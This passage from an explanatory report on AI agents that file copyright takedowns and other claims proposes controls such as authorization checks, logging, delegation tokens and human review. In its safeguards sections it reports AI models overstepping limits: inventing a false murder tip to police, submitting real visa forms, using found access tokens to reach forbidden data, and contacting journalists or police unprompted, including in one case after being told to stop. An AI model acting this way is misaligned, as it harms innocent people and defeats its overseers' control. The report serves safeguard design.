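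Identity checks exclude people without documents and frighten those who have reason to hide. A platform could reduce that fear by verifying a sender or target privately and disclosing their address only under a court order. US law would have to change before targets could benefit fully, because a counter-notice gives the claimant the target's address.

A structured form that asks for the original work, the date of publication and the exact passage copied gives a reviewer three things to check instead of ten pages to read. Erickson and Kretschmer, who reviewed the research in 2021, concluded that notices appear to have become more accurate since Google gave trusted senders structured forms. This is weak evidence, because Google chose those senders for their reliability. Some people's problems may not fit the form's questions, so forms also need space for an explanation. An agent can complete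 a form as easily as a person can, but the form makes the agent's answers easier to verify.

### Keeping material up and using AI to sort claims

A platform could leave material online until the target has had a chance to respond. If it did this for every claim and 95% of claims were right, it would leave up 19 infringing items for every lawful one it protected. For a leaked film, most of the damage may happen in the first week.

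A narrower rule would work better. Platforms could keep older material up for a week after a claim unless the claimant explains why removal is urgent, and exempt intimate images and obvious pirate copies from the delay. Samantha Shokin's video had been online for four years when Media Nov Records claimed it, so another week would have done a genuine owner very little harm. Germany's 2021 law on copyright and platforms already includes a limited version of this rule, which generally keeps certain short excerpts online while the platform decides a rightsholder's complaint. Where only advertising money is at stake, holding it during a dispute, as YouTube does, protects both sides.

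AI could help decide which claims need a person's attention. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are wrong, and a model flags 90% of those along with 5% of the correct ones. Staff would then review about 93 claims instead of 1,000, of which 45 would be wrong and about 48 correct, and the model would miss only five wrong claims. These accuracy figures are invented, and a recipient would need to test its own model on a random sample of claims, including ones the model did not flag.

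Governments already use AI for parts of this work. In Brazil, for example, officials responded to AI-generated medical certificates with better detection tools. But detecting a forged document is different from detecting whether a person used AI to write a claim. A filter that rejects text because it sounds like a chatbot would disadvantage claimants who needed help with the language or couldn't afford a lawyer, while a careful fraudster could rewrite the text until it passed. The model reviewing a claim should instead open the link, compare the works, and look up the cited case.

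A delay for human review harms an honest claimant less than a rejection does, so the model should be allowed to flag claims but not refuse them. Objections should be handled the same way. If a platform uses AI to check takedown notices but lets software dismiss the targets' replies, it will repeat the imbalance in the suspension figures under Article 23.

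## Safeguards inside the agent that files

Late on July 18, 2026, Philadelphia police received a false tip about an unsolved murder from Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model running in an automated test. The model wrote as someone who recalled seeing a person "matching the description" nearby. It had made up the sighting, and the web page it was responding to didn't describe a suspect. Anthropic disclosed the tip on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

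The test had the model invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model's instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying things and making destructive submissions, but "did not rule out form submissions". Anthropic believes the model was only producing sample content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). This is plausible, since the tip served no other goal, but following it up would have wasted just as much of a detective's time whatever the model intended.

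The police website marked the tip as spam, so investigators never saw it. Officials didn't explain why the website did this, so it is hard to know whether the filter would catch the next one. Anthropic found the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on October 7. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them.

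Anthropic also disclosed that a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department after practice sites failed to load. These may be the same forms, but Anthropic has not named the agency.

After finding the tip, Anthropic shut down the testing process and added a validation step for future tests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). It also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behavior. A new blocking tool stopped every case in the report in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic already knew about those cases, so a harder test would use filings the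 tool's designers had never seen.

The model's instructions listed what it must not do, but nobody had thought to include tips to the police. A safer filing agent could submit only the kinds of claims that someone had authorized for each recipient. Software outside the model should enforce this, because Anthropic says training alone isn't yet enough. Software limits can fail too. In other cases from the same report, Claude models found access tokens and used them to get data they weren't supposed to reach.

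### Models that report wrongdoing on their own

A model may also file a claim because it has concluded that someone did something wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes tests in which the model found evidence of serious wrongdoing by its user, had access to a command line, and had instructions to take initiative. It "frequently" took drastic action, such as sending mass emails to journalists and law enforcement. Because the tests combined these conditions, they are weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

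*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) gave agents office tasks in which the files contained staged misconduct, then counted how often an agent reported it to outsiders without the user's instruction or knowledge. The rate varied widely between model families, so no single figure applies to all AI agents. Telling an agent to act morally raised the rate substantially, while giving it a more complex task, or more tools and a detailed workflow, lowered it. A filing service should therefore probably give its agent a narrow job and a clear procedure rather than a general instruction to do the right thing.

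These tests measure how often models report misconduct that is real within the story. False reports matter more to the targets of claims. When Anthropic released Petri, a tool that uses one model to test others, in October 2025, it said that some models had tried to report conduct that the scenario made explicitly harmless, such as a company dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. The models seem to have reacted this way because the story resembled a scandal.

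Even if an agent rarely reports innocent files, its false reports can far outnumber its true ones. Suppose an agent reads 100,000 company files, ten of which contain evidence of fraud. It reports nine of those ten and 0.1% of the innocent files. That makes nine correct reports and about 100 false ones. Testers should therefore include many innocent files and publish the results for those files separately.

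Taking away an agent's ability to submit claims doesn't completely solve this problem. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a simulation in which a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive told Claude to stop raising a safety concern, but Claude kept raising it and helped an employee blow the whistle. Anthropic lists "coaching a human proxy" among the failures it wants developers to measure. A person coached this way still decides whether to file, but may be relying on the agent's account of the evidence.

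### Seven controls, in order

An agent that files copyright claims for clients needs more specific controls. The controls below follow the order of a claim, from first contact with the client to the correction of a mistake.

**Proof of authority.** Before searching, the service should get a signed authorization, a list of works and a list of licenses from the client. It should then confirm them using contact details it found independently. One call to The Dog Book would have exposed the notices that named it as the owner of its own pictures. Ukie could also have asked for proof of ownership before sending notices about *Cookie's Bustle*. But copyright exists without registration, so no register can confirm every owner, and a claimant with a forged contract might still pass these checks.

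Before filing, the agent should open each link, save what it finds and compare it with the client's work. This check would have stopped the HBO notice against search results for "real estate agent" and Enforcity's reports of content that didn't exist. It would also have stopped the notices against Press Gazette, because the supposed originals were about something else. It would not catch a copy backdated to look like the original, because the two texts match.

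The equivalent for lawsuits and complaints is to trace each factual statement to a document or a person. The Philadelphia tip would have failed this check because nothing on the page supported it. The model that wrote a statement shouldn't be the only check on it. ChatGPT wrongly confirmed the invented case in the Nippon Life dispute, but a search of a court database would have shown that the case didn't exist.

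Parts of the check for permission or a legal exception are simple. An agent can look up the client's licenses and work out that Haydn's compositions are in the public domain. Samantha Shokin's case was harder because the song was in the public domain but her recording of it wasn't. An agent would have had to establish who made the recording. It had drawn views on her channel for four years without a challenge, which would have been a good reason to ask a person.

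The agent should also send requests that raise a possible fair use issue to a person. Urban and colleagues found such an issue in 7.3% of the mostly automated requests they checked. At that rate, a batch of 10,000 would include 730 of them, and reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 122 hours.

**Human approval.** Anyone at Anthropic who had read the Philadelphia tip before it went out would have known that it was false. Approval is much less useful when the person approving believes the model's false claim. Graciela Dela Torre chose to file the motions that Nippon says ChatGPT wrote for her, and the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* signed their brief.

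The sworn part of a takedown notice concerns only the sender's authority, so one careful approval per client could cover it for thousands of notices. The unsworn statement about infringement depends on each page, so a person has to approve each notice individually or rely on the earlier checks.

A daily cap on filings wouldn't have stopped a one-off tip, or Enforcity's five or six bad reports a day. Having the agent send a small batch and wait for the results would be more useful, but this works only if the recipient checks the claims. If Enforcity had stopped after its first 20 unusable reports, Automattic wouldn't have received the other 818.

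For each claim, the agent should log the page as it saw it, the work it compared with the page, the result of each check, the instruction it was following and the name of whoever approved the claim. A log doesn't block a claim, but it lets someone find every other claim from the same faulty run. In *Enttech*, the parties disputed whether Okularity's head had considered fair use for each photograph, and a record of when he opened each image and what he decided would have been useful evidence.

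Filing services have a reason not to keep such records, because a log could be used as evidence against them under section 512(f). Platforms could make logs a condition of access to their bulk filing tools. Outsiders would also need to inspect the logs. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, told TechCrunch that Anthropic's disclosure showed the need for "independent, credible, third-party verification".

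**A duty to withdraw mistaken claims.** Every notice should give an email address that someone monitors. Such an address would probably have ended Shokin's dispute with Media Nov sooner. When a service finds an error, it should also withdraw every claim the error caused, as YouTube does after it removes a faulty reference file.

Anthropic told the police nine days after finding the tip, which it says was as soon as its technical review was complete. The wait did no harm because the tip was already in the spam folder, but Anthropic couldn't have known that without asking. It should have sent a short warning the same day and the details later, because a police visit to an innocent person's home, unlike the removal of a video, can't be reversed.

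### Agent identifiers and authenticated delegation

The recipient of a claim can't see most of these controls. It gets a form or an email, perhaps with a name on it, and has to guess whether the named person asked for the claim. Several proposals would let recipients check this.

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) extend the technology behind "sign in with Google" buttons. Their system uses three digital credentials, called tokens, each with a cryptographic signature that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce.

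| Token | Where it comes from | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| User ID | An identity provider that the user already has an account with | Who the user is |
| Agent ID | The provider of the agent | Which agent is acting, and relevant facts such as its abilities and limits |
| Delegation | The user, who signs it | That this user authorized this agent, for which tasks and under what conditions |

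A photographer could sign a delegation token that allows one agent to send takedown notices to YouTube about 200 listed pictures until the end of March. YouTube would check the signatures and whether the notice concerned one of those pictures. The photographer could cancel the token if the agent made mistakes. If Meta had required such a token, the notices against The Dog Book would have failed, because the sender couldn't have produced one signed by the bookseller.

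The tokens show who authorized a claim but not whether it is true. Media Nov could have signed a valid token for its claim against Shokin. A user might also sign a token that allows far more than she intended, as people accept terms of use without reading them. A token limited to listed works and recipients is therefore more useful than one that allows an agent to "protect my copyrights".

A simpler kind of identifier names only the company running the agent. Under Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard, the company signs each request its agent sends to a website, and the website checks the signature against a public key the company has published. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests this way in 2025. The signature shows that a request came from OpenAI's agent but doesn't identify the user.

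If Claude's requests had carried such a signature and the Philadelphia site had checked for it, the police could have set the tip aside and contacted Anthropic in July. A delegation token would have been less suitable, because tip lines have good reasons to accept anonymous information. An operator identifier leaves witnesses anonymous if they file the tip themselves, though it could expose a witness who uses an agent to fill in the form.

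*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes identifiers as one of several tools. Other tools would tie an agent to a legally responsible person, certify how it behaves, or undo what it has done, which the paper calls a rollback. Identifiers make rollbacks easier because a platform that learns an agent was faulty can find all the claims that agent filed.

Dishonest senders won't volunteer an identifier, and anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave it off. Recipients therefore have to give senders a reason to include one, such as faster processing or access to a bulk form. US platforms probably couldn't reject every notice that lacks an identifier, because section 512 doesn't require one. Claims without identifiers would still get through, but staff could spend more of their time reviewing them. That would help only if staff didn't treat an identifier as proof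 that a claim is sound.

### Limits of human approval

Human approval is the control that people tend to trust most, and it is also the hardest to carry out in bulk. If a person spends two minutes on each of 10,000 notices, the review takes

10,000 × 2 / 60 ≈ 333 hours,

or more than eight weeks of full-time work. At $20 an hour it costs about $6,700, or 67 cents per notice. A filing service that charges $29 a month can't pay for much of this.

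Companies under this kind of pressure have had employees approve documents without reviewing them. An employee of the US mortgage company GMAC testified that he signed about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month. Many were sworn statements that he had personal knowledge of the case, which he didn't have. Even if he had spent all his working hours on them, he would have had about a minute for each.

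*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica, 2023) reported that software at Cigna, a health insurer, selected claims for refusal and doctors signed off on them in batches. Over two months, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said the system helped it pay for routine care faster. At 1.2 seconds each, one person could approve 10,000 takedown notices in three hours and 20 minutes.

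More time might not be enough, because people tend to follow a computer's suggestion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. Some of its suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
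| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If 5% of the 10,000 notices are wrong and reviewers catch errors at the rates in the last column, they will find between about 100 and 230 of the 500 bad notices, at a cost of $29 to $67 per error caught. These rates are only a rough guide. Seeing that a page shows the wrong film is easier than reading a mammogram, but judging fair use may be just as difficult, and few filing services would hire reviewers as highly trained as radiologists.

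As an agent makes fewer errors, its reviewers could miss a larger share of them. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a target object in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Someone who has just approved 99 correct notices will probably look less carefully at the next. And if the agent's error rate fell from 5% to 1%, reviewers would have to check five times as many notices for each error they caught, even if they stayed equally alert.

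This argues against having a person glance at everything. For lawsuits, police tips and other claims that are few and serious, someone can read each one properly. For bulk notices, a service could have people study the doubtful cases and a small random sample of the rest. If 5% of the notices are wrong, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of containing at least one error:

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95.

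At ten minutes per filing, checking the sample takes ten hours, compared with 333 for the whole batch. The check can show that the agent has a fault, but most of the individual errors will be outside the sample, so the service would have to fix the fault and run the whole batch again.

How a service presents the notices to a reviewer also matters. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that people relied less on wrong AI suggestions when the design made them think first, for example by having them decide before seeing the AI's answer, though participants disliked the designs that worked best. A filing service could show the reviewer the two works and ask whether they match before showing the agent's conclusion.

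A service could also test its reviewer by planting errors, as airports do when they add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Suppose it hides 20 false notices among 10,000 real ones, and the reviewer catches 12 of them along with 300 genuine errors. If the planted errors are as hard to spot as the genuine ones, the reviewer caught about 60% of both, so there were about 500 genuine errors and about 200 are still in the batch.
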